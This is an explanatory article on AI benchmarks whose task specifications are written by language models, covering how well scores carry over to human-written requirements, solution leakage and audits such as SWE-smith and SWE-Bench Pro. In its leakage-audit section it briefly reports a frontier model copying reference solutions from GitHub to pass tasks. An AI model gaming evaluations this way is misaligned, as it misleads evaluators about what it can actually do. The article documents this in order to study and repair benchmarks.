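# Model-written task specifications in AI benchmarks, and whether results carry over to human-written requirements

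## Specifications, benchmarks and external validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a method for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Each task has a specification, the natural-language text that tells the model what to build, fix or answer. In ordinary work a person writes the specification, such as a user typing a request, a developer reporting a fault, or an engineer setting down requirements (statements of what a system must do for the people who need it). In many benchmarks another language model writes it instead. This takes little effort and is often convenient, but it leaves open whether a model's score on model-written specifications predicts how it will do on human-written ones. Most of the evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers can check answers quickly by running the code.

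The following example is invented. A small company has a Python program that adds up staff expenses by month, and the program crashes whenever an expense has no date. Someone in the accounts office types:

> monthly totals are broken again, think it's the ones with no date. can you fix it

A language model with access to the code and the eventual repair might describe the same fault like this:

> `summarise_expenses()` in `reports/monthly.py` raises a `ValueError` when an expense has an empty `date` field. The function should leave undated expenses out of the monthly totals and return their count under the key `undated`. Results for dated expenses must not change.

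The hurried request leaves nearly everything to the solver model, the model under evaluation. The solver has to find the code, work out that "broken" means a crash rather than a wrong sum, and check the guess about missing dates. It also has to decide what happens to an undated expense, which the program could drop, list separately or reject with a clearer error message. The tidy description settles all of this, leaving only an edit of a few lines. A solver working from the hurried request might drop the undated expenses and log a warning. The accounts office might be happy with that, but the code would still fail a test that checks for the key `undated`. The request is underspecified, meaning it lacks the information needed to determine which behaviour its author wants.

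*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between a detailed report on GitHub, where many developers keep their code, and a user who writes only "this crashes on empty input—fix it." But who writes a specification doesn't determine how detailed it is. An experienced developer's bug report can be as complete as the tidy version above, and a writer model (the model that produces a specification) can write the hurried version on request.

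### The parts of a benchmark item

The specification is one part of a benchmark item. For Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts: an instruction, a packaged computer environment where the solver works, a set of tests, and a reference solution that demonstrates one valid approach.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*, give a more formal version for tasks in which a model repairs an existing code repository. An item is a triple (D, C, T) of a description, a codebase and tests. The solver M sees D and C, can explore the environment E in which the code runs, and returns a change to the code, P = M(D, C, E). The evaluation software applies P to the codebase, runs T, and records r = 1 if the tests pass and r = 0 if they fail.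 Because the solver never sees T, these are hidden tests. The score is the resolution rate, the average of r over all N items:

resolution rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

A model-written specification has to replace only D. In the expenses example, people could still have written the program, the repair and the tests. Some projects replace more. In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues describe a toolkit that plants new bugs in working code, often with a language model's help, before a model writes the report. For *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of terminal tasks, a language-model agent helps build the tests. When several parts change together, nobody can attribute a difference in scores to the text alone.

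### Correct items and representative items

Benchmark builders already work hard to make items correct. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) split correctness into two conditions. Task validity means that a solver can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark targets. Outcome validity means that a positive result indicates success. Both conditions fail in practice. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service simulation, because some requests were impossible by design and doing nothing counted as the right answer.

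*TerminalWorld* includes two mechanical checks of this sort. One runs the reference solution and requires every test to pass, and the other takes no action and requires every test to fail. Both are sensible, but neither involves reading the specification, so the expenses task would give the same results with the hurried request, the tidy description or no specification at all.

External validity is how far a result holds outside the conditions in which researchers measured it. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard list of three threats to external validity from the software engineering methodologist Claes Wohlin and colleagues. The people in the study may differ from the population of interest (selection). Special events before the study may have affected the outcome (history). The surroundings of the experiment, or the material that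 participants work on, may not resemble what people meet in industry (setting). Software engineering researchers have argued for years about selection, mostly over whether students can stand in for professionals, but have paid much less attention to the material.

Unterbusch and colleagues give an example of why the material matters. In one experiment, passive voice in requirements that students had never seen before seriously impaired their work on a later modelling task. A study inside a company found passive voice practically harmless, since the engineers knew the product and could fill in the missing actor. A researcher with only the student experiment would have drawn the wrong conclusion about industry.

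Human-written requirements may not always be more representative than model-written ones. Unterbusch and colleagues asked 31 practitioners to rate whether they could imagine encountering various requirements in their own work. Some requirements came from public datasets of real projects, and GPT-5.5 had written the others a few seconds earlier from the participant's own short account of their domain and system. The most likely answer was "strongly disagree" for the public requirements, at about 36%, and "strongly agree" for the tailored synthetic ones, at about 57%. So a human-written requirement from someone else's project can be further from a person's work than a model-written one about the right project. The ratings measure only recognition, however, and some participants complained that requirements lacked the context they would need to implement or test them. The researchers are also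 more cautious about using such material when the subject of the study is a language model, as it always is in an AI benchmark, because information may leak from the generating step and models may favour their own output.

External validity also needs a target population. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) compares 4,782 sessions of engineers working with coding agents with benchmark tasks derived from issue reports. The sessions covered a far wider mix of work, including questions about the code, planning and review, and users switched between these as they worked. Three public collections of sessions also differed markedly, so the paper recommends that a benchmark name the use case it is meant to represent. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) adds that public tasks differ from work that depends on internal documents or on talking to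 stakeholders. A specification that resembles a good open-source bug report may therefore be realistic for a project maintainer but unrealistic for an accounts office.

### Why builders use model-written text

Cost is an obvious reason to have models write task specifications. Yang and colleagues report an average of 2.54 cents for each model-written issue. Their collection of about 50,000 tasks, built for training, cost $1,360 and took one researcher some 20 hours. Checking the text can still be expensive. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had a model write new versions of two reading-comprehension benchmarks, but paid $1,744 for the 1,242 human answers they needed to weed out ambiguous questions.

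Often no human-written description exists, because developers merge many code changes that no written issue prompted. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) collected 32,079 tasks that have a linked issue and more than 120,000 from changes without one. For the second group, a model wrote the problem statement from the developer's summary and the code change. Planted bugs never have a human-written report, since no user has run into them.

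Benchmark builders also want fresh tasks, because a model may have seen an old problem and its solution during training. *SWE-bench* (2023), which established the practice of testing models on real GitHub issues, therefore proposed drawing new tasks from issues that postdate a model's training. That supply depends on people writing usable reports. Yang and colleagues point out that few code changes both resolve an issue and make meaningful changes to the tests. Using a model to write the task description removes the need for an existing issue.

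Some tasks have human-written descriptions, but poor ones. According to Li and colleagues, underspecified descriptions and invalid tests made many of the original SWE-bench items unsuitable for evaluation, and OpenAI responded with SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset. Badertdinov and colleagues discard an issue unless three separate judge models all rate it adequate. Rewriting a poor description instead of discarding the issue keeps the task, but removes whatever made the original hard to follow.

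In requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system should do, the main obstacle to obtaining data is confidentiality, since companies rarely release their requirements. Femmer, Houdek and colleagues (2025), in *Description and Comparative Analysis of QURE*, cite a catalogue of 57 datasets that researchers had used to study requirements quality. Only 13 were obtainable, ten openly and three on request, and their median size was 20 requirements. The 2,111 Mercedes-Benz requirements that Femmer and colleagues contribute were released only after years of contractual use and after being anonymised. Because real requirements are scarce, some researchers generate requirements with a language model. Femmer and colleagues write that the representativeness of such data "remains to be studied", and the samples they generated were shorter and simpler in structure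 than the industrial text.

Model-written specifications are hardest to check where builders need them most, because researchers may have no human text to compare them against. This can happen with a planted bug, an unlinked code change or a confidential project. If a builder rewrote a poor human description, the original survives and a researcher can run both versions.

### Score, ranking and ability

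Where both versions do exist, the cleanest test is a paired comparison: the same solver attempts the same tasks with a human-written and a model-written specification, and everything else stays fixed. The score gap is then

score gap = score on model-written text − score on human-written text

A positive gap means that the model-written version overstates how well the solver does with the human-written one. Suppose a solver attempts 200 tasks with each version, passing 30 of them only with the model-written text and 14 only with the human text. The gap is (30 − 14)/200, or 8 percentage points. If both counts were 30, the gap would be zero, even though changing the text changed the outcome on 60 tasks.

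Gill and colleagues compared human-written and model-written questions for DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human-written questions and 84.8 on the model-written ones. Their model wrote new questions instead of rewording the old ones, so the 23.1-point difference combines the effects of wording and content. Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of the description better by keeping each task and its reference solution fixed and replacing the original problem statement with a short, casual request in the style of real users. All seven solvers did worse, by 4.0 to 8.0 points and by 6.4 on average. GPT-5.4 did the rephrasing, so this drop is not a gap between human-written and model-written descriptions either, but it shows that changing the description alone can change scores.

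A shift in scores need not disturb the ranking of models. If every solver gains eight points, the order stays as it was. Two solvers change places when the difference between their gaps is larger than the lead one had over the other. Kendall's tau measures how much of this has happened across a whole ranking. Take every possible pair of the n models. Call a pair concordant if both rankings put the two models in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With c concordant and d discordant pairs and no ties,

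τ = (c − d) / (n(n − 1)/2)

τ is divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones, and the share of discordant pairs is (1 − τ)/2. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out a variant for tied models, tau-b, which divides by √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂)) instead, where n₀ is the total number of pairs and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking.

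The seven solvers in Kim and colleagues' results form 21 pairs. Under the short requests, MiMo V2.5 Pro climbs from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and every other pair keeps its order. So c = 19, d = 2 and τ = 17/21, about 0.81. *NormasTCU* (2026) adopts a convention from the retrieval researcher Ellen Voorhees that treats rankings as functionally equivalent when τ is 0.9 or above and as noticeably different when it is below 0.8. With seven models, a single swap of neighbours already lowers τ to about 0.90, so the convention is a coarse guide here. One of the two reversals is also doubtful, because MiMo V2.5 Pro went from one point behind Qwen3.7 Plus to half a point ahead, which is about the size of the reported error.

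Weak entrants can make two rankings seem to agree more than they do, because any reasonable test puts them last. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) shows this for 75 search systems, ranked once by human judgements of their results and once by a model's. The two rankings had a τ of 0.89 for the full set and 0.84 without the bottom 15, and at 0.84 they disagree on roughly 8% of pairs. In the coding example, leaving out the two weakest solvers lowers τ much more, from 0.81 to 0.60.

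Neither number shows whether the benchmark still tests the ability its builders intended. The hurried expenses request tests diagnosis and judgement as well as programming, while the tidy description tests little beyond making the edit. Models that are good at one are probably good at the other, so the ranking could stay the same even though the benchmark no longer tests diagnosis. The risk is greatest with solution leakage, when details of the reference solution or the hidden tests appear in the specification, as the file name and the key `undated` do in the invented example. Expert review may not catch the change. Gill and colleagues found that language researchers often preferred the model-written items to the human ones for following the annotation guidelines, yet most of the models tested did better on the model-written items. A builder who wants to measure how well a solver carries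 out complete instructions has good reason to choose the tidy description, but the choice becomes a problem when people use the score to predict how the solver will perform in the accounts office.

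## Writing a specification from a known solution

The tidy description in the expenses example names a function, a file and a dictionary key that nobody in the accounts office is likely to know. A writer model can supply them because it has seen the repaired code. Builders of coding tasks often work in this direction, starting with a solution and then having a model write a request that the solution would satisfy. The usual steps are:

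1. The builder obtains code that works. It may be a merged change to an open-source project, a single function, or a whole program in which the builder then plants a bug.
2. The builder runs tests. For a bug, at least one test must fail on the broken code and pass on the working code. For a function that the solver will write from scratch, the existing function must pass.
3. The builder shows a writer model the code, or the lines that differ between the broken and working versions, and asks for a description in a particular style.
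4. People, other models or simple filters check the description. Some projects skip this step.
5. The builder packages the description with the environment and keeps the tests out of the solver's sight.

With the SWE-smith toolkit, for example, Yang and colleagues plant bugs in several ways. A model may insert a mistake into a function or rewrite the function from its header and documentation alone, and a script may delete a condition or swap an operator. A model can also undo an old code change, restoring behaviour that developers had corrected or extended. About half of the roughly 100,000 candidate bugs broke a test that had previously passed, and the researchers discarded the rest.

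The writer model then receives the code change that introduced the bug, the source code of a failing test, the output of the test run, and a real issue from SWE-bench Verified as an example of style. The prompt asks for a realistic GitHub issue that matches the example's style, even if the example is badly structured or full of chatter, and that includes a short script to reproduce the bug if possible. It forbids the model to explain the cause or the fix, or to mention which test failed. The model therefore sees the solution and part of the grading criteria, but must describe only the symptoms.

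The method was still in use in October 2026, when *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) described a pipeline that gives the writer model the code change, a failing test, the test's output and two example issues. Other builders vary what they give the model. Badertdinov and colleagues add the developer's summary of the change. They also have a model list the functions and classes that the tests call, with their signatures (the names and types of their inputs). Without such a list, a correct solution could fail only because it used a different name.

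*DSCodeBench* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 data science problems, built from existing functions in GitHub code instead of from bugs. The researchers found that models writing the problems often produced example inputs and outputs that looked plausible but didn't match what the code did. They therefore had the model write everything except the examples, which they generated by running the code. Four of the researchers then edited the problems by hand. The paper later calls the results "human-written problem descriptions", so a benchmark's label may not reveal that a model wrote the first draft.

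### What hindsight adds

A user normally writes a request before anyone has a solution. For example, someone in an accounts office who reports a bug doesn't know which file causes it and probably hasn't decided how the software should handle an expense with no date. A model that writes the specification from a finished fix has both pieces of information.

Seeing the solution can shape the text even if the writer model follows an instruction to describe only symptoms, because the solution shows which symptoms matter. The model can choose an input that triggers the bug every time and leave out an unrelated warning that a worried user would have pasted in. It can also limit the request to exactly what the code change fixes. A user may guess wrongly about the cause and send the solver to the wrong part of the program, which a model that has read the code change is less likely to do.

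People can also write a specification after they know the solution. A developer may track down a bug first, then file an issue with a proposed fix. SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks, has human-written specifications, but people added requirements and interface definitions to the original issues so that correct solutions would not fail the hidden tests for using a different name. A benchmark builder could also show the model writing the specification only the broken program, without the fix. Comparing a typical human-written issue with a typical model-written one therefore also means comparing writers who knew different amounts about the solution.

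Datasets that mix human-written and model-written issues add another complication, because the bugs differ as well as the text. *SWE-Lego* (2026) keeps the issues that developers and users wrote for bugs from a project's real history. For planted bugs, a model writes the issue based on the code change, the failing tests and the logs.

### The SWE-smith comparison

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the bugs the same and changing only the text. They sampled 600 tasks in which a model had undone an old code change, so that the GitHub issue behind the original change could serve as the human-written specification. They compared that issue with three alternatives: a model-written issue, the code and output of a failing test, and a fixed template with a few facts filled in. The solver was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025.

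| Text given to the solver | Successful runs out of 600 | Pass rate | Score of a smaller model trained on the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human-written issue | 319 | 53% | 7.8% |
| Model-written issue | 328 | 55% | 7.7% |
| Code and output of a failing test | 390 | 65% | 7.3% |
| Fixed template | 259 | 43% | 6.4% |

The paper describes these counts as successful runs, and an appendix confirms that each condition had 600 tasks. The same appendix swaps two of the numbers, however, giving 328 to the original issues and 319 to the model-written ones. The score gap is therefore 1.5 percentage points in one direction or the other. Treating the two sets of runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

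√(0.53 × 0.47/600 + 0.55 × 0.45/600) ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 5.6 points either way. The mix-up over the numbers hardly matters, since chance could easily produce either result. But a gap of 10 points would be hard to reconcile with these figures, so this is direct evidence against a large gap in this setting. The analysis would be sharper with the number of tasks that the solver passed with only one of the two texts, but the paper gives totals alone.

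Two features of the experiment may have affected the result. The failing tests stayed in the repository while the solver worked, so it could run them to find out what was broken, regardless of the issue text. This would tend to shrink the differences in results between the texts. The solver evidently didn't always do this, since showing it a failing test raised the pass rate by at least 10 points. The human-written issues were also at a disadvantage because developers had written them about older versions of the projects, and details such as line numbers may no longer have matched the code.

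The templates gave the worst results, even though the probabilities that Yang and colleagues list imply that about 70% of the templated texts named the faulty file, and some also named the function. Many did not describe what the program did wrong or what it should have done. For this solver, the location of the fault seems to have been less useful than a description of the behaviour to look for.

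The result applies to human-written issues that people had already screened for clarity, from popular Python packages whose users are often programmers. A hurried message from an accounts office would be much harder for the writer model to imitate. The experiment also used only one solver, so it provides no evidence about whether model-written issues would change a ranking of solvers.

### Why good training text can be a poor test

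Yang and colleagues intended SWE-smith for training, and the last column of the table shows results for that use. They fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, on 259 successful runs from each condition and tested it on the 500 human-written issues of SWE-bench Verified. The model scored 7.8% after training on runs from original issues and 7.7% after training on runs from model-written issues, a difference of half a task.

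This result is encouraging for anyone who wants cheap training data, but the experiment was too small to detect modest differences. The reported errors are 1.5 to 1.9 points, so even the templates, at 6.4%, are not clearly worse than the human-written issues.

Larger experiments of this kind still wouldn't show that model-written text is valid for evaluation. During training, the text only has to prompt runs worth imitating. The researchers discarded failed runs and used the same number of successes from each condition, which removed any direct effect of the pass rate. An evaluation, however, reports the pass rate. If a specification makes a task too easy, the solver's work may still be a good example for a smaller model, but the score will be misleading.

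In another experiment in the same paper, Yang and colleagues sorted tasks into easy, medium and hard, and the solver passed 58.6%, 41.0% and 17.0% of them respectively. They then trained four small models on successful runs of increasing difficulty. The models scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no clear trend. Tasks can therefore differ more than threefold in pass rate and still be about equally useful for training.

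The wording of a task can also change what a model learns without changing its score much. The small model trained on model-written issues tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of its 500 test runs. After training on runs where the solver had seen a failing test, it did so in only 127, presumably because the solver had rarely needed to reproduce the bug in those runs.

Yang and colleagues say that SWE-smith's tasks are not suitable for evaluation as they stand, because the solver can see the tests and nobody has checked the issues for missing information or solution leakage. They suggest deleting the failing tests from the repository and checking the issue text. They also say that planted bugs would need a thorough comparison with real issues to justify using them to evaluate models.

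### When the description narrates the code

SWE-smith's prompt at least forbids the writer model to explain the fix. *ComplexCodeEval* (Feng, Chong and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, shows what can happen without that rule. The researchers collected functions from GitHub and asked models to write each one from its signature and docstring, the short description that programmers attach to a function. Many of the original docstrings were brief or ambiguous, so the researchers showed each function to a writer model, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, and asked for a docstring "suitable to be used as a prompt for code generation".

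One of their examples comes from jsoup, a Java library for processing web pages. The original docstring explains that the method tries to convert a comment into an XML declaration, and returns null if it can't. The generated docstring narrates the implementation:

- check whether the data is a valid declaration, and return null if not
- build a piece of XML from the data and parse it with jsoup's HTML parser
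- check that the body of the parsed document has at least one child element
- create the declaration from the first child's tag name and the first character of the data
- copy the first child's attributes across

The generated docstring is a very direct form of solution leakage. With the original, the solver has to work out how to recognise and parse a declaration, whereas with the generated one, most of the task is transcription.

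Feng and colleagues checked the generated docstrings by repeatedly sampling 100 and revising the prompt until the docstrings contained only necessary description, matched the function's inputs and outputs, and correctly reflected its purpose and content. But a check for accuracy may not catch leakage, because a step-by-step account of the code can also be accurate.

The researchers then ran nine models on Python functions with both kinds of docstring. They measured the output's similarity to the reference code with CodeBLEU, which compares wording, syntax and data flow, and edit similarity, which compares the text more directly. With the generated docstrings, average CodeBLEU rose from 24.55 to 27.88 and average edit similarity from 29.50 to 33.50.

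Every model improved, but StarCoder2-15B gained only 1.15 CodeBLEU points while StarCoder2-7B gained 7.56. Five of the 36 pairs of models changed order, for a Kendall's tau of 26/36, or about 0.72. Some of this reordering is probably noise, because the top four models were within about a point of each other on the original docstrings and each task used no more than 100 functions. Models related to the writer model showed no sign of a special advantage. The three DeepSeek-Coder models gained 2.6 points on average, less than either of the other two families.

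These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old and the benchmark didn't use hidden tests to score this task. A docstring that describes the reference code naturally leads to code that resembles it, even when different code would work just as well. The higher scores are therefore good evidence that the docstrings conveyed implementation details, but weak evidence that the programs were more correct. Feng and colleagues attribute the gains to fuller and more accurate descriptions. That may be part of the explanation, but their experiment can't separate the benefit of a clearer request from that of a leaked solution.

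Narration can also be deliberate. Ouyang and colleagues require each description in DSCodeBench to include a section on the "logic" of the code. In one problem, the solver must write a function that computes a contrastive loss, a measure used in machine learning to compare two sets of data. The logic section includes instructions to normalise both inputs and then combine them using Einstein summation, a compact notation for multiplying arrays. The reference code does this, but ordinary matrix multiplication would give the same answer, so the solver doesn't need to be told to use Einstein summation. The code also multiplies the final result by twice one of the inputs. A fair description has to include this step because it changes the answer and a solver couldn't guess it from the function's name.

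GPT-4o, the best of the ten models that Ouyang and colleagues tested, solved 39.2% of the problems, so the narration doesn't make them trivial. The descriptions average 474 words, compared with 140 in DS-1000, an earlier benchmark based on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. But the solutions are also longer, averaging 22.5 lines compared with 3.6.

### Whether docstrings matter at all

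A leaky docstring would do little harm if solvers made little use of docstrings, an idea that one study seems to support. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) took 400 Python classes (bundles of related functions) from real projects and removed the code inside them. Seven models then filled in the missing code, given all the original docstrings, a random selection of them, or none.

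Removing every docstring lowered the average pass rate by between 0.4% and 3.1%, depending on the model and the set of classes. None of these differences remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The pass rate did not change in 2,267 of 2,615 individual comparisons.

"Synthetic" in the title refers to ClassEval, an earlier benchmark of 100 tasks that people wrote by hand, not to model-written specifications. The models passed 84–89% of tests on ClassEval, compared with 25–34% on the real classes. The docstrings in the experiment all came from the original projects, so Rahman and colleagues compared more documentation with less.

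This experiment might also have missed some of the value of documentation. A program generated the tests from existing code, and on average they exercised only 58.7% of the branches in the real classes, so they may not have covered some of the behaviour that the docstrings described. The solvers also had to write each class without seeing the rest of its project, and many of the failures involved missing attributes or wrong types. A sentence about what a class is for wouldn't necessarily prevent these errors.

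The two studies are compatible. An original docstring often repeats what a programmer could infer from the function's name and inputs, so removing it may make little difference. The generated jsoup docstring contains a sequence of steps that a programmer couldn't infer from these, so Rahman and colleagues' results don't show that adding such a docstring would be harmless.

### Leaks in human-written issues

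People sometimes give away the solution too when they write or discuss an issue. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 tasks from the original SWE-bench that GPT-4 had passed using SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. Three of the researchers independently compared each solution with the developers' own fix and read the issue and its discussion. In 82 cases (33%), the issue or its comments set out the solution. One issue, for the mathematics library SymPy, contained the exact code change. The proportions were almost the same in two smaller versions of the benchmark, at 37 of 112 passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 18 of 54 in SWE-bench Lite.

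Probably less than a third of all human-written issues contain the solution, because a leak makes a task easier and leaky issues are therefore likely to be over-represented among the tasks that a solver passes. Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions in the comments, which help only if the solver receives them. GPT-4 might have passed some of the 82 tasks without the leak, so counting them all as failures would be too harsh.

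Some users paste a suggested fix into the issues they write, so an agent working for a project's maintainers will sometimes receive issues that reveal the solution. Removing these issues makes a benchmark a better test of problem-solving but less representative of the actual work. Removing leaks has no such drawback when a model writing the specification reveals the solution because the benchmark's builder showed it the fix.

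### Auditing for leakage

Builders can use the prompt to try to prevent leakage, as Yang and colleagues did, and then check the descriptions for any that remains. Badertdinov and colleagues refined their prompt to reduce leakage and added a filter for suspicious descriptions. When they checked 509 of the model-written problem statements, 23.0% showed some leakage, including 2.4% that gave away the solution explicitly. The 23.0% here and the 33% from SWE-bench don't show that models leak less than people, because Aleithan and colleagues looked only at tasks that a solver had passed and counted only clearly stated solutions.

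The most detailed audit, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), covers human-written specifications. It reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro using two methods. In the first, an AI agent compared each specification with the tests and the reference solution, looking for six kinds of fault. It treated very long lists of requirements as a possible sign of leakage because they often transcribed the reference code. In the second, four combinations of model and software attempted every task, and a judge model decided whether each failure was the fault of the solver or the task. The two methods together flagged 200 tasks, and 23 professional engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags.

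The engineers' rule was to specify every behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, without explaining how the solution achieves it. For example, the original specification for a task from the email program Tutanota told the solver to change the error-handling code around a particular decryption call. The revised version describes which error the application should report when decryption fails, and the solver has to find where to make the change.

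In the expenses example, the rule would remove the file name but keep the key `undated`, because a hidden test checks for it. As long as the test requires that key, the builder has to choose between a request that sounds like the user and one that is fair to the solver. A test that accepted any sensible way of handling undated expenses would avoid this choice, but such tests are harder to write.

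Leakage was much less common than missing information. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 22 tasks mainly because of leakage, and 141 because the tests required something missing from the specification. One specification required solvers to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two solvers did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. The engineers repaired the task by stating that the `.app` ending should be removed. They discarded other tasks whose tests depended on how the reference code happened to be written, because explaining that would have given away the solution.

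Automated flags for leakage were not very reliable. The engineers rejected 26 of them, more than for any other kind of fault, and confirmed a leak in 22 tasks. A leakage rate based only on a model's judgement could therefore be quite inaccurate, so builders need people to check at least a sample.

For each repair, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution wrote code from the revised specification. The repair went into the benchmark only if that code passed the hidden tests. This check protects against removing too much from the specification, but it can't detect one that still gives away the solution, since such a specification is easy to implement.

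Careful wording also can't stop a solver from finding the solution elsewhere. While preparing the new version, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. After they blocked access to GitHub, the model still passed only 237 of those tasks.

The eleven systems tested resolved between 87.2% and 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the final version. With scores this high, any remaining leaks can't inflate the results by much.

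## How model-written requirements differ in wording

Researchers who can't get real requirements often name a system and ask a language model to list its requirements. One might expect these to be shorter, simpler, clearer and more uniform than requirements written by people. Each property needs to be tested separately, because a short sentence can be vague and a varied vocabulary can express the same few ideas.

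### Six measures of wording

Femmer and colleagues used six measures to compare real and generated requirements. This invented requirement illustrates how the measures work: "When the door opens, the alarm rings and the alarm light flashes."

- Sentence length is the number of words, here 12.
- The number of clauses is the number of units with their own subject and verb. This sentence has three, because the door opens, the alarm rings and the light flashes.
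- Parse-tree depth captures how deeply a sentence nests. A program links each word to the word it depends on, and the depth is the longest chain of links below the main verb. One chain here runs from "rings" to "opens" to "door" to "the".
- Lexical density is the share of words that remain after removing numbers and very common words such as "the" and "and". Seven of the 12 remain, which gives 0.58.
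- Lexical diversity is the number of different word stems divided by the number of remaining words. "Alarm" appears twice, so the ratio is 6/7, or 0.86.
- The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The alarm sentence has 16 syllables and a grade of 4.8. None of the six measures detects ambiguity. For example, "The system should be fast" is short, simple and easy to read, but a developer can learn almost nothing from it.

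### Shorter and simpler sentences

Femmer and colleagues compared QuRE, their Mercedes-Benz dataset of requirements for electronic devices in cars, with four other collections of real requirements and with the Brown corpus, a sample of general English prose. They also had GPT-4.1 write three sets of 500 requirements. The first prompt was only "Generate 100 software requirements", which they ran five times. The second named a system, such as a hospital management system or a financial trading platform, and they ran it once for each of five systems. The third also told the model to act as an experienced requirements engineer in that field.

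| Collection | Words per sentence | Clauses | Parse-tree depth | Lexical density | Lexical diversity | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuRE | 21.65 | 2.14 | 5.89 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 11.01 |
| PURE (part) | 19.42 | 2.17 | 5.72 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 11.36 |
| PROMISE | 19.89 | 2.34 | 5.45 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 9.82 |
| Security requirements | 28.64 | 3.08 | 6.49 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 14.77 |
| User stories | 24.14 | 3.91 | 6.16 | 0.47 | 0.11 | 10.50 |
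| GPT-4.1, basic prompt | 9.56 | 1.36 | 3.49 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 6.55 |
| GPT-4.1, named system | 8.68 | 1.22 | 3.60 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 7.70 |
| GPT-4.1, named system and role | 11.51 | 1.41 | 4.17 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 8.04 |
| Brown corpus | 18.29 | 2.36 | 5.08 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 7.65 |

The averages for sentence length, clauses, depth and reading grade don't overlap between the generated and real sets. The generated set with the longest sentences averages 11.51 words per sentence, compared with 19.42 for the real set with the shortest. The generated sentences also vary less in length and structure.

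Average depth and reading grade rose each time the prompts added context. But prompts that named a system produced slightly shorter sentences, with fewer clauses, than the basic prompt did. The averages therefore only partly support the clear progression towards more complex text that Femmer and colleagues describe.

The requirements in QuRE may be longer than ordinary car requirements. A researcher originally picked them because they contained "weak words" such as "adequate" or "special", which can signal vagueness, and longer sentences are more likely to contain one. But the four other real collections have sentences of similar length or longer, so this selection can't explain the gap.

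The prompts are a more serious concern, because asking for 100 requirements at once encourages the model to write one-liners. The model sometimes grouped its requirements under headings such as "user management". The researchers removed these headings, so some requirements may lack context that they would have included if written to stand alone. Femmer and colleagues call this kind of generation naive and don't claim that models can't write more realistic requirements.

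### A newer model and a fuller prompt

The pattern did not hold for the requirements that Unterbusch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 tailor to each practitioner's system. The model wrote 20 at a time in the format the participant knew from work, either conventional specification statements or user stories, which follow the template "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]". In both formats, the generated requirements had parse trees about as deep as those of the study's public requirements and tended to have longer sentences.

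Unterbusch and colleagues suggest two explanations, the added context and the more capable model, and say they can't separate them. Other things changed too. The prompt called for a fifth as many requirements and set a format, and the user-story template itself adds clauses. Half of the 310 generated requirements had also been through a second step, in which GPT-5.5 inserted a "smell", the requirements engineers' term for wording that may indicate a problem, such as an optional part or a weak verb. Inserting a phrase could easily lengthen a sentence.

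The experiment is good evidence that model-written requirements don't have to be short and simple. It doesn't show that they match the requirements the participants use at work, because the researchers didn't have those. Every human-written requirement came from one of ten public projects, and each participant saw a randomly chosen project in their preferred format. The much higher ratings for the generated requirements are therefore probably due more to their subject than to their style.

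Length also depends on what the model has to describe, as the long docstrings generated from finished code for ComplexCodeEval showed.

### A more varied vocabulary

In the QuRE comparison, the generated sets had the *higher* lexical diversity, at 0.18 to 0.28 against 0.04 to 0.15 for the real collections. However, the generated sets were also much smaller, and this ratio falls as a text grows because writers reuse words. Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, describe the effect using Heaps' law. A text of L words contains roughly

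V = αL^β

different words, where α and β are constants and β is less than 1. The ratio V/L is then αL^(β−1), which shrinks as L increases. They found values of β between 0.53 and 0.61 in six collections of more than a billion words each.

After the removal of common words, QuRE has 26,788 words and the GPT-4.1 set with named systems has 3,228. If β is 0.6, cutting QuRE down to 3,228 words would multiply its diversity by

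(26,788 / 3,228)^0.4 ≈ 2.3

and raise it from 0.12 to about 0.28, the same as the generated set. With a β of 0.7 the result would be about 0.22, so the correction is rough, but text length clearly accounts for much of the difference.

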